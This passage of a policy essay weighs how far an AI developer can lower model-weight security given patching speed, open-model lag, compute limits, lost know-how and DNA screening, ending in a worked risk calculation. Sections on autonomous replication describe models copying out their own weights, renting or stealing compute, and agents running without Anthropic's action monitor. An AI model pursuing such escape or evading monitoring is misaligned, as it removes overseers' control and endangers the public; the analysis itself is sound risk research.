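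Worryingly, different people using similar tools often find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone using the same model as Anthropic would probably find even more of the same flaws.

A thief might also take the list of findings. In November more than 30,000 of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished. Many may be worthless, but any real, unpatched flaws on the list would save an attacker the trouble of searching. A developer should therefore guard the list as carefully as the weights.

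Waiting 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw is sensible when few others could find it. But if the model that found the flaw has been stolen without anyone noticing, the thief could use it to find the same flaw and would have another 90 days to exploit it.

### How long weight security helps

Weight security protects against a given set of flaws only until people have installed the patches or an equally capable open-weight model appears, whichever comes first. After that, an attacker either has none of those flaws left to exploit or can download a model that can exploit them. If patching takes *P* days and open models trail by *L* days, security helps for min(*P*, *L*) days. A thief who takes the model on day *t* gains whatever remains of that period.

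AISI estimated *L* in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short cyber tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

In the fast case below, maintainers take two weeks to write a patch and users install it within a week, as most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey said they did. In the slow case, the patch arrives only at the end of the 90-day disclosure period, and users then take 107 days to install it, which is Moody's median. Both cases count from the day the closed model is released and assume that the model finds the flaws that day.

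| Case | Time until patches are installed | Security helps for, if open models trail by 4 months | Security helps for, if open models trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | 14 + 7 = 21 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Slow patching | 90 + 107 = 197 days | 122 days, when the open model arrives | 197 days |
| No patch ever | No end | 122 days | 213 days |

If someone steals the model on day 30, the thief gains nothing from these flaws in the fast case, but in the slow case has 92 to 167 days to attack with a model that other attackers don't have. The slow case also understates the risk, because a median of 107 days means that half the flaws are still open after that.

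AISI measures how far open models lag by comparing release dates, but a model can be stolen before its release. If a company holds a finished model for two months before releasing it, open models will catch up six to nine months after the model could first have been stolen. Security matters most at the start of this period, when few flaws have been patched and no open model is nearly as capable.

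Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, gives a rough check on the rule. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview had now arrived. By that measure, the head start lasted just under five months. By then, Anthropic's ledger listed about 200 open-source flaws as fixed, but the open model arrived before most of the others were fixed.

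But it is hard to say when two models are "equally capable". In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of unguarded open models. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American models. Barry used a different index and found a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

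Two models can also match on one cyber skill and differ greatly on another, so comparing them on overall cyber ability is too coarse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. But when asked to exploit 41 flaws to gain full control of a browser component, it succeeded on none, while the best closed models averaged 20.

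### New flaws and stronger models

The rule applies to a fixed set of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. VulnCheck counts 93,450 entries published in the public catalogue of software flaws between January and early November 2026. Each new version of a program may contain flaws that nobody has searched for, and the period in which a stolen model is useful starts again for those flaws.

Stronger models also find flaws that weaker ones miss. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Fixing every flaw that Opus 4.6 could find would not have protected Firefox from someone who had stolen Mythos Preview.

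AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat the trend. At that rate, an open model that trails the best closed model by four to seven months can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long. Open models keep trailing as closed ones improve, so stealing the newest closed model would always give attackers capabilities they can't download. The rule can justify less security for an old model that open ones have overtaken, but not for a company's latest model.

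Patching known vulnerabilities may not stop the latest models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with modern protections and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)). The models worked out new techniques during the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

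Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run real network. Nobody was watching for intruders, the testers had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than planned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. It advised organisations to patch within hours rather than days, and expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

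### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run because developers will catch flaws before releasing their software. One good reason to agree is that a software maker can search its code before an attacker sees the finished product, and one fix protects every user who installs it. Defenders can use open models too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find holes in real networks. The experts he cites expect more attacks soon but think defences will catch up over time.

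The Cloud Security Alliance is more worried about the near future. In April it warned that attackers would gain disproportionately because organisations had designed their patching routines for a slower pace (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). A case from 2026 supports this. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models that were no longer the best available. The models supplied much of the skill he lacked, and he was careless enough to edit his CV on a server from which he was launching attacks.

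So far, there is no sign of a general surge. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter, and people still chose the targets. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, it knows of only two that anyone has exploited in real attacks. Verizon's report gives a much higher figure for AI's role, 32% of compromises that began with a software flaw, but it drew on Anthropic's data about people misusing Claude.

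The absence of a surge in attacks is weak evidence for relaxing weight security. For most of the period, the strongest models were available only through companies that could refuse requests and ban accounts, and nobody is known to have stolen one. If those limits on access are part of the reason attacks haven't surged, theft would remove them.

Uren concludes the opposite from the progress of open models. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and wants governments to concentrate on hardening their systems. He is probably right about any particular model after a year. But browser makers and cloud companies can fix a great deal in four to seven months, and a theft in the first month would take away most of that time.

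Defenders may well gain more in the long run, but a developer choosing a security level today has to plan for the months when many known flaws remain unpatched. Automated defence doesn't yet justify lower security for a new model that can find and exploit serious flaws. Faster patching on average wouldn't be enough either, because a thief can choose a target that patches slowly. If browsers update within a day and a regional water company takes a year, someone who wants to cause severe harm will attack the water company.

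## Computing power as the remaining limit on stolen AI research and autonomous agents

Someone who steals a model to build weapons or attack computers still has to get past an obstacle in the outside world, such as a DNA supplier, a shortage of uranium or a well-patched network. A thief who wants the model for AI research avoids these obstacles, because writing code, running experiments and training new models don't require a laboratory to accept a job or a supplier to ship dangerous material. The main thing the thief needs in bulk is computing power.

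The thief needs computing power to run many copies of the stolen model and to train better ones, and these take very different amounts. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

### How many copies could a thief run?

The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, according to Barnett. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold such a model. Those eight chips can serve many agents at once. Counting each agent as a copy, the number a thief can run is:

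copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

A chip's output depends on the model's size and on how much text each agent keeps in its context. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens a second when writing answers, or 1,850 per chip. A stolen American model might be larger and slower, so the table uses three illustrative rates. It assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second and that the thief uses every chip to run agents.

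| Tokens per second per chip | Copies per chip | Copies on 64 chips | Copies on 100,000 chips | Chips needed for 30,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 128 | 200,000 | 15,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 640 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2,560 | 4,000,000 | 750 |

The last column uses 30,000 copies because Anthropic's most-used internal platform had roughly that many agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The thief with 64 chips could run at most 9% of that number. The thief with 100,000 chips could run at least six times that number, even at the slowest rate.

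Fifty tokens a second may be too high for a typical agent, because agents spend time waiting for programs to finish. Mint also reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per decision, an agent would need only 12.5 tokens a second, and every copy count in the table would be four times as large. The small thief would still have at most about 10,000 copies, a third of Anthropic's total.

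The two thieves differ just as clearly in what they can afford. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year, so an OC3 criminal group's entire $1 million budget would rent them for about seven months. If a chip costs $30,000 to buy, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. Only some states and very large companies can afford that.

### Training a successor

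Suppose training a new model takes 10,000 chips, Barnett's lower figure, for 100 days. That is 1 million chip-days. The thief with 100,000 chips could finish in ten days, while the thief with 64 would need 43 years.

The small thief could wait for better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that these cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The requirement would have to fall by a factor of 156 before 64 chips could do the job in 100 days. This would take about four and a half years at the slow rate and a little over one year at the fast rate. Leading developers would have more capable models by then, but a model that is dangerous today would be just as dangerous when the thief trained it.

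The thief could also improve the stolen model instead of training a new one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that methods applied after the main training can add major capabilities at low cost. In their earlier paper on halting dangerous AI, Barnett and colleagues treat this later training as a separate activity for authorities to restrict. A rule that limited only very large training runs would not cover it.

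The stolen model might itself find training methods that need less computing power. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve these methods just by running, without any large training run. If so, a limit on training would give much less protection than one would expect from the figure of 43 years.

But testing the model's ideas takes chips too. In September 2026 OpenAI called computing power "another gating factor" for progress and said it might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though its supply of chips had also grown a lot. A thief who has 64 chips and uses them all to run agents has none left for experiments. At the middle rate in the table, a state with 100,000 chips could run 30,000 agents on 3,000 of them and keep 97,000 for experiments and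 training.

### Export controls, cloud checks and chip tracking

The United States has required licences to ship the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. According to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), officials justified the controls partly by citing threats from "both AI training and inference at scale". Inference means running a trained model, so the controls are meant to limit both kinds of computing a thief would need.

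The rules have moved in both directions since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, and in May the Trump administration dropped it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export chips such as the H200 to China, and began judging them case by case. A developer that had relaxed its security in 2024 because of export controls would have seen those controls loosen.

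Smugglers also get around the rules. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At ten copies per chip, even 10,000 chips could run 100,000 agents. The chips went to many buyers, so no single thief would have them all, but a government could gather a useful share. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, which makes them hard to trace.

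The controls still do some good. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Having fewer chips also slows training, even for a state with plenty to run a stolen model.

But a thief can rent chips instead of owning them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement wouldn't catch a thief who only runs a model someone else trained. The identity check is more useful, because a provider could refuse a customer who can't explain who they are. But an order for 64 chips is ordinary, the thief can try providers in other countries, and a false identity may pass, as it has for North Korean IT workers. Confidential computing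 may also stop a provider from seeing which model its customer is running.

Barnett wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting, which would keep chips in a few large data centres. This would make identity checks more valuable, because fewer people would have their own chips.

Location verification might show where the chips that people own have gone. One method times a chip's reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking built into chips their lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning it had no working prototypes. They gave their highest rating to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, which needs no new technology. Nvidia has since developed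 optional location software, but Barnett argues that a tracker is useless for this purpose if its owner can switch it off.

| Control | Criminal group | State with few chips | State with large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Don't stop it from renting, or buying in a country that has chips | Slow it down, unless it can smuggle | Limit what it can add, not what it has |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Could stop it, if nearly all providers check | Could stop it, but a front company may pass | Don't matter, because it has its own chips |
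| Location verification on future chips | Could expose diverted chips | Could expose smuggled chips | Shows only that the chips are in its data centres |

None of these controls would do much to stop a state in the last column. It could install the stolen model on chips it bought legally or made itself, and no one outside would know. Governments could agree to inspect each other's data centres, but Barnett expects them to resist inspections of military sites, which may also house AI chips.

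Very small clusters are hard to control for a different reason. Barnett considers a hypothetical international agreement to move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. He concludes that a catastrophically dangerous model could "very likely" run on a cluster too small to fall under the agreement. He bases this judgement on how few chips a leading model needs, and he didn't test it. He also doesn't address whether such a small cluster could run enough copies to compete with Anthropic. Governments could lower the size limit, but he thinks monitoring clusters of a few chips may be prohibitively difficult.

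Limits on computing power therefore constrain criminals much more than large states. Good DNA screening might support a move from SL3 to SL2 for a model that helps with biological weapons, but criminals' limited computing power is a weaker reason to make the same move for a model that does AI research. A criminal group with 64 chips could profit from such a model by selling it to a state or rival company with 100,000, and a limit on the group's chips would not restrict the buyer's.

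### Agents that support themselves

The comparison with Anthropic's 30,000 agents matters if a thief wants to compete in AI research, but much less if the danger is a model that acts on its own, because a few copies may be enough to start with.

Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to get computing power, copy its weights to new servers and cope with attempts to shut it down. A thief might release a model with this ability on purpose or lose control of it. The model could also copy out its own weights, and Google says security for weights should protect against this as well as outside thieves.

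The rent for a few copies is low. At $3 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs $24. If each chip runs ten copies, the server holds 80 agents at 30 cents an hour each. Agents that earned more than this on average, perhaps through online work or scams, could pay their own rent and use the rest to rent more servers. They could also steal computing power by breaking into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But besides breaking in, they would need to earn money steadily, get past identity checks and move a terabyte of weights without anyone stopping the transfer.

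Barnett accepts that some models might spread widely without being close to able to cause large-scale harm, but he says a dangerous one could be extraordinarily hard to stop once it had spread. He cites a RAND report that explored measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. He doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres have shielding.

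Smaller models make computing power even less of a limit. Puri simulated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Most of the campaigns would run on a single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, or on an Apple M2 Ultra, and neither needed an export licence. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign, even at his highest estimates. He also examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a particular benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

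Puri didn't test leading models or agents that copy themselves, and he says it isn't proven that such small models are good enough to carry out the campaigns. A stolen frontier model is far too big to run on an ordinary laptop today, but the thief could distil it into smaller models, which would be much easier to hide.

Stricter limits on chips wouldn't solve this problem. Puri measured ordinary uses of AI in business and research, including predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and found that they needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop this work too.

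Even a thief who wants only AI research could end up with agents that nobody controls. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's internal agents before they carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A thief's 640 agents, each acting every 80 seconds, would take about 690,000 actions a day. If they behaved like Anthropic's, Anthropic's monitor would block about 15 of those. Some of those blocks would be false alarms, but a thief without a monitor would let all 15 actions through.

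### What the weights leave out

The best argument for less security is that a model's weights are only part of what makes its developer fast. A thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the company's researchers, its data or the software that assigns work to thousands of agents and checks the results. Google uses this argument to justify stopping at SL3 for the lower of its two AI research thresholds.

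In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants.

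Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that is even roughly right, individual output rose far more than the pace of progress, which only doubled, so other things must limit the pace. But the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and the productivity and progress figures cover different periods. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

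AI research still depends partly on people. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It does not work entirely without people in any area Anthropic measured. A thief would therefore need supervisors who know what to ask for and can recognise a bad result.

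Anthropic also acts as if its know-how is valuable without the weights. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Other developers don't have Claude's weights, so the information must be useful without them. McCandlish also called it commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only reason to withhold it.

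A thief with only the stolen weights would therefore probably work much more slowly than Anthropic, though how much more slowly depends on the thief. A criminal group has no AI researchers and would lack nearly everything else it needs. A rival company or a well-funded state laboratory has its own researchers, data and software, and could use the stolen model in place of a weaker one. A lack of know-how mostly limits thieves who also have too few chips, so it adds little protection against those with enough.

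The thief may also steal the know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes it harder to guard than a file on a secure server. They have drawn up five security levels for it, parallel to those for weights, and say that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how. But intruders who can defeat level 4 would have little trouble with level 2. A thief can also learn some of the methods used to make the weights from the weights themselves.

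If a company protects its weights less because a thief would lack the know-how, it has to protect the know-how properly, which could be a bigger burden than the one it avoids. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect measures such as isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and they think protecting know-how would conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does.

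A capable model can also replace some of the knowledge and people the thief lacks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling 15 months later. Published papers leave out a company's secret methods, so this ability helps only with public knowledge. But a model that could do the work of a whole research team, a capability level for which Google recommends SL4, would also replace many of the people the thief is missing.

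## Calculating how far the required security level may fall

DNA screening can stop a criminal group but rarely a state, and a shortage of chips limits a thief only until they find a buyer for the weights who has plenty. To turn judgements like these into a security level, a developer has to know how much of the total risk comes from the people each defence stops. Even a short calculation with rough numbers can help.

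### The formula

For each kind of thief, the developer multiplies the chance of a theft by the chance that the thief then causes a catastrophe, and adds up the results. It then adds a term for onward leak, because the person who causes the catastrophe may have got the model from a state instead of stealing it. If criminals and states are the only thieves, the yearly risk at security level *L* is:

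risk at *L* = *c*(*L*) × *h* + *s*(*L*) × *g* + *s*(*L*) × *k* × *h*

Here *c*(*L*) and *s*(*L*) are the yearly chances that criminals and states steal the weights, and *k* is the share of state thefts that leak to criminals. The chance of a catastrophe is *h* once criminals have the model and *g* once a state has it. Both cover the stolen copy's whole life and count only catastrophes that wouldn't have happened without the model. Adding the terms overstates the risk when two thefts happen in the same year, but only slightly when the probabilities are small.

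Better weight security lowers *c* and *s*. An outside defence lowers only the terms for the people it constrains, which are shown in the earlier grid of thieves and users. DNA screening lowers *h*, so it reduces the risk from criminal theft and from leaks, but it does not lower *g*.

### How a safety case counts outside defences

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build one for a model that its developer still controls. They consider novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Expected harm is the number of serious attempts a year times the average chance of success, times the damage from each success.

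An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep working. The developer estimates this chance for an attacker with no model, with an unguarded model, and with a guarded model, where finding ways around the safeguards takes extra time. The model's uplift is the expected harm with the guarded model minus the expected harm with no model.

Clymer and colleagues say that outside defences lower the damage from a successful attack or the attacker's chance of success, whether or not the attacker uses the model. These defences don't make the safeguards harder to get around. Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year and each success kills 10,000 people. If 0.1% succeed without a model and 0.5% with an unguarded one, expected deaths are 1,000 and 5,000 a year, so the model adds 4,000. Screening that stops 80% of the attempts that would have succeeded cuts the added deaths to 800 a year.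 A vaccine programme that halves the deaths from each attack cuts them to 2,000, and the two together cut them to 400.

For a stolen copy, the developer should use the figures for the unguarded model. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attacks take time to prepare. A developer that reacts within a month can keep the risk below the limit, if necessary by restricting access to the model. But a developer can't restrict access to a stolen copy, so the risk keeps rising until it reaches the level the outside defences allow.

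Their model leaves out states. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it doesn't count any attempts that DNA screening deters, though deterrence may be much of screening's benefit. A developer could assume fewer attempts to account for this, but it would need evidence that people are giving up.

### A worked case

Suppose that at SL3 criminals have a 1% chance of stealing a model each year and states have a 20% chance. At SL4 the chances fall to 0.2% and 5%. A catastrophe follows 1% of criminal thefts and 0.5% of state thefts. In a tenth of state thefts, the model leaks to criminals, who are then as dangerous as if they had stolen it themselves. DNA screening blocks 80% of criminals' attempts to cause a catastrophe and none of states'.

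All of these numbers are invented, and the 80% is more than anyone can claim for screening today.

At SL3 without screening, the calculation is:

- criminal theft: 1% × 1% = 0.01%
- misuse by a state: 20% × 0.5% = 0.1%
- leaks: 20% × 10% × 1% = 0.02%

The total risk is 0.13% a year, or about 1 in 770. If criminals have the model, screening lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. The risk from criminal theft then falls to 1% × 0.2% = 0.002%, and the risk from leaks falls to 20% × 10% × 0.2% = 0.004%. The risk from misuse by states stays at 0.1%, so the new total is 0.106%. The same steps give the figures for SL4.

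| Source of risk | SL3 | SL3 with screening | SL4 | SL4 with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal theft | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.0004% |
| Misuse by a state | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Leak from a state to criminals | 0.02% | 0.004% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| Total | 0.13% | 0.106% | 0.032% | 0.0264% |
| Total if states never misuse the model | 0.03% | 0.006% | 0.007% | 0.0014% |

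At SL3, screening blocks four-fifths of criminals' attempts but removes less than a fifth of the total risk. Moving from SL3 to SL4 removes about three-quarters of the risk. Even perfect screening would leave a risk of 0.1% at SL3, three times the risk at SL4 without screening.

The result is very different if states never misuse the model themselves. SL3 with screening then has a risk of 0.006%, roughly equal to the 0.007% at SL4 without it. All of this risk comes from criminals, who get the model in 1% + 2% = 3% of years at SL3 and 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7% of years at SL4. The two risks are close because moving from SL3 to SL4 makes criminals about four times less likely to get the model, while screening makes them five times less likely to succeed with it.

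The case for SL3 therefore depends mostly on how likely a state is to cause a catastrophe with the model. SL3 with screening is as safe as SL4 without it only if no more than about 1 in 15,000 state thefts lead to the state itself causing a catastrophe, compared with the 1 in 200 assumed above. Testing how much the model helps expert virologists might show that it would help a state very little, but it's hard to see how such a test could support a probability as low as 1 in 15,000.

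Screening is a stronger reason to move from SL3 to SL2, because that move mainly makes theft by criminals more likely. Suppose that at SL2 criminals have a 5% chance of stealing the model and states have a 22% chance, only slightly higher than their chance at SL3. With screening, the risk is 0.01% from theft by criminals, 0.11% from misuse by states and 0.0044% from leaks. The total is about 0.124%, just below the 0.13% at SL3 without screening. If states' chance of theft were 24%, the total would be about 0.135% and the move would fail the test.

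Vaccines and masks reduce deaths whoever the attacker is, including a state. For SL3 to match SL4 in expected deaths, they would have to prevent about 75% of the deaths expected at SL3. That would be very difficult but possible, whereas no amount of DNA screening could achieve it in this case.

### The risk a developer is willing to accept

Comparing SL3 with screening to SL4 without it can make SL3 look better than it is. If DNA suppliers screen, they do so whatever level the developer chooses, so the developer is choosing between SL3 with screening and SL4 with screening. In the worked case, the risk is 0.106% at SL3 and 0.026% at SL4. Even if states never misuse the model, the risk at SL3 is more than four times as high.

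A developer that takes a discount therefore always gives up some safety it could have kept. This can be reasonable if the remaining risk is low enough and the money saved does more good elsewhere, but the developer has to say what "low enough" means. Clymer and colleagues want developers to do this by turning risk levels described in words into a numerical limit.

In the worked case, screening lowers the required level from SL4 to SL3 only if the limit lies in the narrow range between 0.106% and 0.13%. A limit of 0.15% would permit SL3 without screening, and a limit of 0.05% would require SL4 even with it. If states never misuse the model, the range in which screening lowers the level is much wider in relative terms, from 0.006% to 0.03%.

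The developer should choose the limit before it does the calculation. Otherwise it could pick whichever limit permits the security it already has.

### Changing the least certain inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. It assumes that states never misuse the model themselves, which is the assumption most favourable to SL3.

| Change | SL3 with screening | SL4 without screening | Is SL3 at least as safe? |
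|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006% | 0.007% | Yes |
| Screening blocks 72% of attempts | 0.0084% | 0.007% | No |
| Screening blocks 50% of attempts | 0.015% | 0.007% | No |
| The screening law may lapse | 0.012% | 0.007% | No |
| Half of state thefts leak | 0.022% | 0.027% | Yes |
| States' chance of theft at SL4 is 2% | 0.006% | 0.004% | No |
| States' chance of theft at SL4 is 10% | 0.006% | 0.012% | Yes |
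| Criminals are a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe | 0.0006% | 0.0007% | Yes |
| Criminals can also use the model for cyberattacks | 0.021% | 0.0105% | No |

The 72% is the chance of stopping a single order if the industry meets IFP's targets for 2030. SL3 needs screening that blocks at least 77% of attempts, so meeting those targets isn't enough unless deterrence makes up the difference.

Suppose the law that may lapse has a 95% chance of staying in force each year, and an attack is equally likely in any of the ten years after the theft. The law would then still be in force for about 76% of attacks, so screening would block about 61% of them (0.76 × 80%).

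The leak rate matters surprisingly little here. More leaks make both options more dangerous, but screening works against a group that receives a leaked copy just as it does against a group that stole one. The leak rate would matter much more for a defence that worked only against the original thief.

The result depends heavily on how much SL4 reduces theft by states, which is among the least certain inputs. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about the higher security levels. If SL4 hardly slows a state, the developer loses little by staying at SL3, but it should then consider whether it needs SL5.

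The chance that criminals cause a catastrophe is also very uncertain, but changing it multiplies both columns by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which column is larger. A developer can therefore compare two options without knowing this chance, but still needs it to check whether either option stays below a fixed limit.

The last row shows why all the risks from stealing the same weights file belong in one calculation. It adds an assumed 0.5% chance that criminals who get the model cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack. DNA screening doesn't affect this chance, so the cyberattack risk adds 3% × 0.5% = 0.015% at SL3 and only 0.7% × 0.5% = 0.0035% at SL4. The 0.5% depends on how quickly software vulnerabilities are patched and how quickly open models catch up with the stolen one.

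### Defences that fail together

A developer may want to count several outside defences at once, such as screening by DNA suppliers and checks by contract laboratories. Suppose each blocks 80% of attempts. If the two defences fail independently, 4% of attempts (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, but if they always fail on the same attempts, 20% do.

Most real pairs will fall in between. The share of attempts that gets through is the chance that the first defence fails, times the chance that the second also fails when the first has. If the first chance is 20% and the second is 50%, then 10% of attempts get through. A developer can't work this out by testing each defence separately, because it needs to know how often the second defence fails on attempts that the first one missed.

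In the worked case, if states never misuse the model, two defences would cut the risk at SL3 from 0.03% to 0.0012% if they fail independently, but only to 0.006% if they always fail together. A developer that assumed independence when the defences always fail together would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. If states do misuse the model, the totals are 0.101% and 0.106%, so the same mistake matters little, because neither defence reduces the main source of risk.

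Outside defences will probably fail together when a capable model is involved. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, lists help with planning an attack among the capabilities of concern. A model with this capability might help its user both to get past DNA screening and to avoid the police. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise warns of weaknesses in both model safeguards and list-based DNA screening.

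Weight security and outside defences may also be less independent than they look. Criminals who can steal a well-guarded model are probably more capable than the average criminal group, and some of the same planning and patience would help them get DNA. Suppose screening blocks only half the attempts by groups that steal the model themselves, but still blocks 80% of attempts by groups that receive a leaked copy. If states never misuse the model, the risk at SL3 with screening is then 1% × 0.5% + 2% × 0.2% = 0.009%, which is higher than the risk at SL4 without screening.

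Tests can share weaknesses too. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the people who attack a safeguard separate from those who design it, so that they don't share blind spots. The same precaution makes sense for outside defences. If one team writes the rules for DNA suppliers and laboratories and then tests both, it may overlook the same kind of attack twice.

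### What forecasters expect from safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the forecasting survey that comes closest to supplying real numbers for this calculation. For the survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records.

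The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates for a series of imagined situations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
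|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| As in the row above, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

AI help raised the median by 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards removed 0.85 of those points, or about 89% of the increase. Using 89% in the formula as the share of attempts that DNA screening blocks would be a mistake, because the 0.4% is for a package of measures. Under that package, governments would require leading models to stay proprietary, companies would protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute's summary gives no figure for screening alone.

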